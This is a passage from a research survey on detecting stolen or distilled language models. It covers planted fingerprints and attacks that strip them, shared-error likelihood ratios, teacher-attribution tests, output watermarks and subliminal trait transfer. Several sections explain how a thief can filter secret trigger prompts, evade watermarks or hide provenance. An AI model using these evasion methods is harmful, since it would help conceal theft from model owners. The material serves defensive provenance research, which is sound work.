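A thief who suspects that a model contains marks can look for them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, eight of them planted. They assumed a thief who has the weights and knows how each scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts or keys. The attacks defeated all the test questions for six of the planted schemes, including both 2024 designs and the scalable one. They defeated 94% of them for a seventh and 65% for the French-style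 watermark. The model remained useful to ordinary customers.

The attacks exploit whatever makes a mark recognizable. A host can refuse prompts that look like gibberish, or alter answers that the model gives with unusually high confidence. A statistical mark is harder to isolate, but it can also appear in ordinary answers, from which the thief can learn part of the pattern and counteract it. Natural-looking prompts are harder to filter. By one measure, the prompts in Instructional Fingerprinting were about 70 times as hard for a language model to predict as the stories in KinGuard, which was not among the ten schemes.

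Not finding a mark is therefore weak evidence that a suspect model wasn't stolen. A match is still informative, because these attacks would not make an unrelated model give the planned answers.

### Would a distilled student carry the mark?

If the answers collected from the owner's model to train a student model include none to the secret prompts, the student should not learn the planned responses. A match on those prompts would then point toward copied weights rather than distillation, a distinction most tests based on answers alone can't make.

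*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) directly tests whether student models pick up a mark called PROSE, which appears in answers to school mathematics problems. The researchers trained each student on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, varying how many were to mathematics problems. They then asked 100 test questions and counted more than 22 marked answers as a match.

| Mathematics problems among 1,000 training prompts | Marked answers out of 100 |
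|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 200 | 82 |
| 800 | 93 |

Fifty relevant prompts were enough to pass the mark on to a student model. A rival that distills a frontier model will probably ask it about mathematics, and may well ask it questions in French, so a mark tied to such a broad subject can't distinguish a stolen copy from a student. Some owners may want a mark that spreads through distillation, and *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes one for exposing the practice.

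Narrow secret prompts should better separate copied models from distilled ones, but the evidence is less direct. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing methods for planting secret responses do not reliably pass them to student models, but that triggers built from tokens common in training data do pass. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a planted habit of refusing certain requests transferred weakly when the student learned from text, and substantially more when it learned from the teacher's probabilities. An owner trying to identify copied weights should therefore choose rare prompts and withhold full probabilities.

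A thief who privately distills a stolen model does have those probabilities, so the student model might show the mark too. The match would then correctly suggest theft, even though the student's weights are not copied.

A model that wasn't stolen could also match if the secret got out. An insider might leak the prompts, or the owner might publish them during a dispute, and anyone could then train a model on the answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues assume that a mark becomes public once the owner has used it. A service that forwards prompts to the owner's model would also produce a match, but the owner could find the secret prompt in its own traffic. Descent from the same public model would not explain a match if the owner had planted the mark only in its private version.

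### The mark has to come first

Mistral's Arthur Mensch said the leaked Miqu file was watermarked, so at least one commercial developer has marked a model it gave to a customer. He did not describe the mark or say whether it would have survived a serious attempt to remove it.

A lab that wanted this protection would have to mark every version worth stealing. If it planted the marks just before release, a thief who took an earlier saved version would get a model without them. The lab would also have to check the marks after each round of its own fine-tuning, because that training can erase them as easily as a thief's.

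## How much do shared mistakes prove?

An owner that planted no marks in its model can still check whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. A teacher suspects copying when two students hand in the same wrong answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. This suspicion depends on students who work alone rarely choosing the same wrong answer. But researchers have compared language models from different companies and found that they often do choose the same one.

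### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree whenever both are right.

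| | Hugging Face | Helm (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

The random levels differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the Helm questions have four. Both averages include some related models, so the figures for unrelated pairs would be a little lower.

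Related models make the same mistakes more often than unrelated ones. On the Hugging Face data, agreement on errors was 0.066 higher for models from the same company and 0.076 higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for other features. More accurate models also agreed more, and on Helm accuracy mattered far more than a shared company. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company would add only 2 percentage points. The owner of a frontier model is comparing two very accurate models, so the average agreement across a leaderboard is too low a baseline.

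Models sometimes appear to share a mistake because the test itself is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of these, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

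Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. The correlation between errors averaged 0.42 for frontier models from different companies and was 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, but it was only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. On that test, an examiner could not have used shared errors to tell another Gemini model from a competitor's frontier model.

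### A match nobody has explained

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the test, and they chose different wrong options on only about four of them. By comparison, two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relation between the Google and Writer models.

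That number is very hard to explain by independent training, but several other explanations fit. Writer might have had a license to use Google's model, or one service might have passed its requests to the other. The leaderboard might also have filed one model's answers under both names. Agreement this close is more likely to come from a single model or a single set of answers than from a model and a descendant that had much further training. Like a match between weights, it does not show which model came first.

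A later Writer model, Palmyra X5, also has a close match. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favorite color, in four languages. He could not distinguish one company's flagship from an open Qwen model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identifies the pair as Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, and reports that each was the other's nearest neighbor among 94 models. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, but building on Qwen's public weights would not require theft. Parikh cautions that the match does not prove descent. Palmyra X5 appears to receive hidden text with each request, which may affect its answers.

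### From matching answers to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the owner's model and the suspect both miss 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 97 of them. Assume that a copy would match on 97% of such questions, the rate for the two Llama models, and let b be the rate for unrelated models. The likelihood ratio for a copy over an unrelated model is then

(0.97 / b)⁹⁷ × (0.03 / (1 − b))³

The first factor comes from the 97 matches and the second from the three differences.

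| Agreement between unrelated models (b) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | About 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.87 | About 470 |

The first baseline, 0.60, is the Helm average. The second, 0.87, illustrates a higher baseline using the figure from the Colombian law test. That figure may not measure quite the same thing, because if it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, agreement between pairs would be lower. Even so, raising the baseline from 0.60 to 0.87 weakens the evidence from overwhelming to fairly strong. With the higher baseline, an owner that had put the odds of copying at 1 to 100 would raise them to 4.7 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

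Both ratios are still too high, because the formula treats the questions as independent. If ten questions depend on the same misunderstood statute, ten matching errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If the 100 questions carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the ratios would shrink to their fourth roots, about 16,000 and 5.

Examiners can avoid some of this dependence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within a single model, these groups appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the answers were drawn independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a tendency to choose certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model. An examiner should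 therefore use a new seed for each question and rotate the answer options, so that a shared bias toward "C" does not look like shared knowledge.

The formula also uses the same rate b for every unrelated pair, although some are far above average. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 agreed on 97% of its errors for some unknown reason, the likelihood ratio could never go much above 1,000, however many questions the examiner asked. One of the 2,485 pairs among Helm's 71 models matches almost perfectly, and nobody has explained why. An examiner who wants a ratio in the millions would have to show that such matches between unrelated models are much rarer than that.

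### Correcting for tempting answers

Agreement means less when a question has one wrong option that almost everyone falls for. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They took the cases in which at least one model of a pair was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then compared this with an expected rate:

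expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often the other models agree with each other when they are wrong. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If each model is wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.6, the expected rate is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. An observed rate of 0.27 would give a κ of 0.14.

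That is close to the reported average, so pairs of models shared more errors than tempting options alone would produce. Some of this excess may come from hard questions, since the expected rate is calculated as if the two models fail independently.

An examiner can apply the same idea to one question at a time. If a copy repeats the owner's wrong answer 97% of the time, each match multiplies the odds of copying by 0.97 divided by the share of unrelated models that choose that same answer when they get the question wrong.

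| Unrelated failing models that give the same wrong answer | Factor for one match |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.02 |
| 60% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 97 |

A hundred independent matches on answers in the top row multiply the odds by only about 8. Two matches multiply them by about 380 when 5% of unrelated models give each answer. The owner should therefore look for rare errors rather than collect many ordinary ones.

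### Why independent models converge

Developers train on much of the same web text, so their models learn many of the same associations and misconceptions, but this effect is hard to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with long identical passages. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that much of the measured similarity came from the language, topic and tone that any two sensible answers to the same question share.

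One-word answers avoid that problem because they either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models 96 simple questions, usually eight times each. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. In the 20 categories with comparable surveys of people, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' replies but only 36% of people's first responses.

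Similar training recipes seem to strengthen preferences that the web text has already created. Parikh tracked OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer published a version from each stage of training. Before the model learned to follow instructions, it gave the other models' favorite answer 23% of the time. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised that share to 54%, and later stages changed it little. Yet even before fine-tuning, the model ranked that favorite above the other popular answers in 68% of categories. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise concludes that the convergence is latent in models before instruction training.

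Text written by other models is another likely source of shared mistakes. In OLMo's fine-tuning data, a simulated random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, but it shows how one model's habit could spread to another without anyone copying weights or deliberately distilling a competitor.

Shared benchmarks may contribute to shared mistakes too, because developers tune their models toward the same tests and some of the questions leak into training data. In the one case where researchers could check, leakage did not explain the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and 0.78 when the questions that might have leaked were excluded. Surprising events must account for part of that correlation, since they make every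 forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Strangers that look closer than relatives

Two independently trained models can converge so much that one resembles the other more than it resembles its own fine-tuned descendant, as happened in the Pythia experiment described earlier. The choice of comparison models helps explain why the test was misleading. Kuditipudi and colleagues used ten other models, which scored between 0.49 and 0.65, so the independent Pythia model's 0.80 looked extraordinary. It would not have stood out in a group that included models trained on nearly the same text.

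Mistral's models are a similar case. On another published test, versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B had a matching score of 0.70, higher than version 0.1 scored with any of its own fine-tuned versions. Yet Kuditipudi and colleagues describe versions 0.1 and 0.2 as independent.

Related models can also give different answers. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model, but in Parikh's census their favorite answers differ in 40 of 96 categories. He also tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers, after allowing for how often each model gives unusual answers. No pair passed, even though many were close relatives. He found a signal only when he pooled whole families. For 56 of 93 models, the nearest neighbor was a relative, compared with about 43 expected. A suspect that shares few of the owner's odd answers may therefore still be a descendant.

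### Which mistakes carry the most weight

Common misconceptions are the weakest evidence because many models share them. A model's high confidence in a wrong answer does not make the mistake more distinctive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 and Claude models choosing the same wrong answers to hard science questions with high confidence, though the study was small and the overlap was not statistically significant.

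Models often name the wrong company as their maker, so this mistake is limited evidence of theft. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named another company. Five claimed to come from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, with some making more than one claim. In *STEMMA* (2026), too, models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If about one model in ten says it comes from Anthropic, that statement can multiply the odds that a model is a stolen Claude by at most about 10, even if a stolen copy would always say so. A thief could also easily stop a stolen copy from saying so with a line of hidden instructions.

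Some of these errors have nothing to do with theft. One of the models that claimed to be Anthropic's came from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 identity trials on four reasoning models. In one trial, OpenAI's o4-mini called itself Claude Instant, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Chatbot conversations in web text are a more plausible explanation than copied weights.

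Models are less likely to share tokenizer faults by accident. A tokenizer can contain tokens that rarely occur in training text, and a model may respond strangely when given one of them. If two models respond strangely to the same strings, they probably share a tokenizer. But companies can legally reuse a published tokenizer, and there appears to be no published estimate of how often unrelated models that share a tokenizer also share its faults.

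Services charge by the token, so an examiner can sometimes identify the tokenizer from the bill. Parikh found a hosting service whose "Llama 4 Maverick" gave one-word answers like those of Google's Gemma 4. In two of three trials, the model identified itself as Gemma 4. The service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, which exactly matched Gemma 4's counts. The real Maverick used 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official model but did not address the token counts.

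The self-description would have been much weaker evidence alone. In another case, a service was selling "DeepSeek V4 Flash", but the model's reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google". Its token counts fit DeepSeek's tokenizer if a fixed block of text had been added, and Parikh left the case unresolved.

Arbitrary rare errors are the best evidence of this kind, because neither the question nor common knowledge favors them. *Forty Questions* shows how quickly such choices add up, although its one-word answers are preferences and not errors. Parikh first records how often each model gives each answer. The estimated probability that a model will give a particular answer is

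(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)

where n is the number of times it gave that answer before, N is its total number of recorded answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose a new reply to "Name a smell" is "petrichor", the scent of rain on dry ground. One model said this in all six of its recorded answers, another never did, and V is 20. The probabilities are 0.76 and 0.0125, so this single word favors the first model by a factor of 61. If both models had always said "lavender", that reply would not have separated them.

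With 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. Hidden instructions lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. It always chooses the nearest model on its list, so it returns a match even when a new model has no true match on the list. The method is much better at recognizing a model it has already recorded than at finding that model's altered descendants.

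The owner has to measure how rare an answer is, because models that avoid the obvious choice tend to agree on the next one. In Parikh's census, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. When he asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

Shared errors that come from private data, like the misread bamboo characters that exposed Llama3-V, are even stronger evidence. Ordinary convergence between independently built models cannot explain them, but distillation can.

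## Can distillation be told apart from copied weights?

A student learns from its teacher's answers and receives none of its weights. It therefore tends to write in the teacher's style, set out its reasoning in the same way and repeat some of the same mistakes. Some of the habits it could pick up are easy to spot. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted stock phrases in 200 answers to mathematics problems from each of several models. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66. A rival can suppress such phrases by telling the teacher how to format its answers, so most tests for distillation look for subtler patterns.

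A distilled model often starts from public weights, so it has both an ancestor and a teacher. DeepSeek, for example, trained Llama 3.3-70B on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. A weight comparison should link the resulting model to Llama, and a test for distillation should link it to R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) separates tests of "parameter ancestry" from tests of which teacher produced the training answers.

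However, a match on a distillation test does not rule out copying, because a stolen copy should predict the owner's answers at least as well as a distilled model would. Rawat and colleagues left close relatives of each suspect out of their list of possible teachers because those matches would have been trivial.

### Comparing a suspect with its own earlier version

Rawat and colleagues try to identify which of several candidates taught a model. They compare the suspect with a reference, an earlier model from the same line that ideally has not trained on any candidate's answers:

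1. Put the same questions to every candidate and collect the answers.
2. Calculate the suspect's loss on each answer. This is minus the log-probability per token, averaged over the answer, so a lower loss means a better prediction.
3. Calculate the reference's loss on the same answers.
4. Find how much better the suspect does than the reference, average this for each candidate, and pick the candidate with the highest average.

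For a question x and a candidate's answer y, the score is

f = −(ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y))

where ℓ_S is the suspect's loss and ℓ_R the reference's. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate teacher | Suspect's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

The suspect predicts A's answers best, but so does the reference, perhaps because A's answers are so plain. Only B's answers are much easier for the suspect to predict than for the reference, so B is the likely teacher.

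To test the method, the researchers trained four small models, with 1.5 billion to 4 billion weights, on about 1,000 answers at a time from Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3-70B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. With three teachers and two sets of questions, this gave 24 students, and the researchers kept the 19 that had improved on their starting models. They added a fourth candidate teacher, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. They identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 19 students from the suspect's loss alone, but for all 19 from the score with a reference, even when they used programming tasks to examine students trained on mathematics and reasoning questions.

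In one experiment, the right teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 answers. The signal would be weaker in a real product, because that student had trained on nothing else since the reference. Even so, a match gives little indication of how much a rival distilled.

The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it. When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces (the working it writes out beforehand), the method never picked R1. Many developers of closed models hide these traces, so an owner has its own model's traces but usually only answers or summaries from competitors' models, which makes it hard to compare the candidates fairly.

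### Was there a teacher at all?

Some candidate will always rank first, so Rawat and colleagues added two significance tests. One counts the questions on which a teacher named in advance outscores every other candidate. With four candidates and 200 questions, the chance of that teacher ranking first on every question by luck is 0.25²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. The p-values they report for the 19 students range from that figure to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹.

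These p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because the null hypothesis is that the candidates rank in random order. If a model's new training data resembles one candidate's writing, the model could consistently favor that candidate without having been trained on any candidate's answers.

The other test asks whether any candidate taught the suspect. It uses the margin δ between the two highest average scores, and a threshold τ chosen from models of known origin:

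t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

Here N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the top two candidates' scores. The researchers switch to a rank-based test if the differences are far from a normal distribution. They multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates to correct for picking the best one. They declare a match only if the same teacher ranks first on two separate sets of questions, with a corrected p-value below 5% on each.

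| Models tested | Models used to set the threshold | Teacher detected | False match after removing the real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experimental students | Included other students of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| 19 experimental students | Only students of other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 public students of R1 | The other six | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The size of the signal depends more on the teacher than on the student, which is why the threshold transferred badly to a new teacher. An owner could avoid this problem by distilling its own model and setting the threshold from the resulting students. It is harder to fix the false-match checks, which included only models that had learned from some teacher and so do not show how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had none.

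### Trying the method on QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call the results "preliminary exploration". One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work and has an interest in the outcome of two of the cases.

The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With the preview version as the reference, DeepSeek's R1 ranked well ahead of the other candidates on both sets of questions. The dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after Alibaba's November 2024 preview and before the final QwQ-32B in March.

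For R1, the researchers used an older and much smaller DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Because o1 and its successor o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, the researchers also checked for this pattern. They calculated each suspect's loss on o1's answers with these characters intact and again with codes in their place, subtracting the reference's loss each time. Replacing the characters raised the adjusted loss by 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four students that the researchers had distilled from o1 and at most 0.04 for nine models that probably had not learned from it.

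That is about 13 times the largest increase for a known student of o1, so something besides ordinary distillation, such as the choice of reference, may be inflating it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase was 0.32 with one reference and 0.83 with another.

GPT-OSS had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model, instead. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. OpenAI might have trained GPT-OSS on R1's answers, but it could also have used its own o1, and R1 and QwQ may have learned o1's patterns. The ranking cannot distinguish between these explanations, and o1 was at a disadvantage because its original reasoning traces are hidden.

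The method therefore works best when the developer used a single teacher's answers in the last stage of training. The examiner also needs a suitable earlier version of the suspect and a way to calculate the suspect's log-probabilities for text that other models wrote. An open model can meet these conditions, but a closed chatbot rarely will.

An owner that gets only text from the suspect can instead calculate how well its own model predicts the suspect's answers. Rawat and colleagues tried this without a reference model and found the right teacher for 9 of the 19 students. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to models that process images, but adds reference models to account for easy questions and shared training data. It reports evidence of distillation under three techniques.

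### Building students for comparison

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, answer the question of false alarms more directly. They train two groups of "shadow" models whose history they know, and ask which group the suspect resembles:

1. Take 500 questions that the suspect's developer is thought to have put to the owner's model.
2. Train 50 shadow models on the owner's reasoning traces for these questions, and another 50 on reference answers that did not come from the owner's model. Each shadow sees a random half of the questions.
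3. For each question, measure how well every shadow predicts the owner's trace, and fit a normal curve to each group's results.
4. Calculate how much more probable the suspect's result is under the distilled group's curve than under the independent group's, and take the logarithm.
5. Add up the logarithms for all the questions.

Suppose that on one question the distilled shadow models have an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the independent ones −1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect at −0.85 then has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.25, which means this result is only 1.3 times as probable for a distilled model as for an independent one. Single questions in the experiment were almost as uninformative, with an AUC of 0.67, but the totals over all 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly.

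The test computes the p-value by ranking the suspect's total among those of the independent shadows, so the questions need not be independent of one another. With 50 shadows, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 51, or about 2%. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspects and shadows all started from Llama 3.2-3B. When Chen and Du trained suspects on paraphrased traces, the test still flagged them at the 5% level, but the suspects' totals fell between the two groups.

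The independent shadows learned from reference answers and not from another company's model. A rival that had distilled a third company's reasoning model would therefore belong to neither group, and the test might wrongly place it with the owner's students. Training shadows at frontier scale would also be expensive, and the rival's training method probably differs from the owner's.

The same approach could test for copying if the owner added a third group, made of altered copies of its own model. The owner could then calculate a likelihood ratio between copying and distillation, which none of these tests provides. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

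### Marks that students pick up

An owner can also mark the answers it gives out, so that any model that trains on them acquires the mark. The simplest way is to favor a secret set of "green" tokens, as in the French watermark described earlier. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* concentrates the effort where a student is most likely to learn from it. A small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. If q is the proxy's probability for a token and L its total probability for all green tokens, the owner's software adjusts the token's score in proportion to

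q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for any other

With L at 0.5, a green token that the proxy considers 40% likely gets an adjustment of 0.2, and one it considers 1% likely gets 0.005. Half the vocabulary is green at each step. If a suspect picks green tokens in a share g of n test contexts, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n × (g − 0.5)²)

A share of 52% in 10,000 contexts gives a p-value of about 0.0003. In the school mathematics experiment, the p-value for student models was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green-token mark that left the teacher equally accurate. Stronger marks damage the teacher's answers more, so an owner may want to mark only replies to suspicious accounts. A rival that buys conversations from ordinary customers would then get unmarked text.

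Other watermarks leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged on average, so the owner can apply them to all of the teacher's output. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 student models for such a watermark, using only the students' text. The method calculates how a small probe model's weights would have to change to produce that text, removes the part of the change that unmarked models have in common, and compares the rest with the changes that the teacher's marked text would cause. Ranking the owner's real key among decoy keys gives the p-value. The false-alarm rate was 0.1%.

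| Preceding tokens that determine the mark | New method | Older token count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% of students detected | 29% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning did not remove the mark, but further training on unmarked text weakened it. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026. Anthropic is also adding its watermark to older models, and expects it to survive copying and some editing.

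These marks come from the software that chooses each token, not from the weights. A thief who runs stolen weights with ordinary software therefore produces unmarked text, as te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) point out in *WoE Wrote It?*. If a suspect model's text carries such a mark, its developer probably trained it on answers from the owner's service. Theft is then a less likely explanation, though the developer may have both stolen the weights and trained on the answers, or the owner may have trained the original model on its own marked answers.

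### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, but not between models that had started from different random weights, so at first it looked like a natural test of ancestry.

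Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher gains a new trait through a small change to its weights. Training the student to match any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights partly in the same direction, so the student picks up the trait even if the outputs are unrelated to it.

Later experiments weakened the link between subliminal learning and a shared starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on numbers generated by small Pythia and OLMo models that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

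| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |

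The trait still passes most strongly between identical models, but it also passed well between some unrelated pairs. The largest gain between Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order was 61 points. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, identical pairs had no consistent advantage. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the models don't need closely matched starting weights, but *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025) found that transfer depends strongly on them.

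Nobody appears to have turned the effect into a test of ancestry. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) comes closest. It measures how far a student has moved from a shared base model toward its teacher, but this requires access to the models' internal activations, and an examiner with that much access could compare the weights directly.

A test might be more useful against a closed model that customers can fine-tune. Cloud and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, without seeing any weights. An owner could give its model a harmless trait, have it write lists of numbers, fine-tune the rival's model on them and check whether that model picks up the trait. In Tang and colleagues' data, a gain above every control was about 5 times as common for the same Pythia model as for an unrelated one, and 2.3 times as common for OLMo. Even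 if these ratios held for large models, picking up the trait would be only modest evidence of copied weights. Failing to pick it up would be weak evidence against copying, because traits passed only weakly even between identical copies from early in training.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists tests that an owner might combine. Its entries apply only to students that started from weights unrelated to the owner's. Some entries are based on reasoning rather than experiments, and two are unknown because nobody has published a training-order test on a distilled student.

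| Explanation | Weight comparison | Training order | Planted response | Shared errors | Teacher identification | Owner's query logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, run as they are | Related | Match | Yes | Nearly all | Owner's model | Nothing |
| Stolen weights, altered | Related, unless hidden | Weaker match | Often | Many | Owner's model | Nothing |
| Stolen weights as a private teacher | Unrelated | Unknown | Possible | Many | Owner's model | Nothing |
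| Distillation | Unrelated | Unknown | Unlikely | Many | Owner's model | Heavy use, unless through third parties |
| Shared public ancestor | Related, as is the public model | No match with the owner's later training | No | Many | No clear teacher | Nothing |
| Routing | Does not apply | Match | Yes | Nearly all | Owner's model | The forwarded requests |
| Independent training | Unrelated | No match | No | Some | No clear teacher | Nothing |

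Weight comparison is the only method here that reliably distinguishes an altered copy from a distilled model. Planted responses can help, but only if the secret prompts that trigger them stay out of the rival's training data. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distilled teacher models with planted responses on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the secret trigger. In two of three model families, comparison models trained on those prompts without such a teacher learned the planted response almost as well as the distilled models did.

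### A stolen teacher and a clean student

The hardest case is the thief described earlier, who uses a stolen model only as a private teacher and sells a student model that contains none of the stolen weights. This now differs from ordinary distillation mainly in that the thief never had to query the owner's service.

This suggests an argument for theft. If a suspect shows strong signs of distillation and the owner's logs contain no matching queries, the answers may have come from a stolen copy. How much the silence proves depends on u, the chance that the owner would find nothing in its logs even though the rival had used ordinary distillation. A thief's private queries never reach the logs, so the likelihood ratio for theft over distillation is about

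1 / u

If the owner would miss one distillation campaign in ten, the ratio is 10. Starting odds of 1:100 for theft over distillation would then rise to 1:10, which is about a 9% probability of theft. If the owner would miss half of all campaigns, the ratio is 2 and the probability would be only about 2%.

There are good reasons to think u is high. Resellers mix a rival's queries with those of unrelated customers, and a rival can buy old conversations, as described earlier. It can also download public collections, such as OpenR1-Math, the set of reasoning traces from Hugging Face that Chang and colleagues used, and train on them without querying the model that produced them. A rival might also have distilled a third company's model that had learned from the owner's. In that case the owner's logs would contain only the third company's queries, perhaps from years before.

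A student that reasons exactly as the owner's model does in private may still have been trained without inside access. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders have extracted hidden traces at scale from encrypted parts of replies. Others have expanded answers and short summaries into artificial traces that give a student much of the benefit of training on the originals.

An owner could test the answers in its logs instead of looking for suspicious accounts. Chen and Du's test already uses logged questions, and the owner could run it separately on the answers that each large group of accounts received. If the suspect model predicts one group's answers unusually well, those answers probably reached the rival, perhaps through a reseller, which would favor ordinary distillation. If no group stands out, theft becomes somewhat more likely, although the rival might have obtained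 the answers through a route that the owner did not check.

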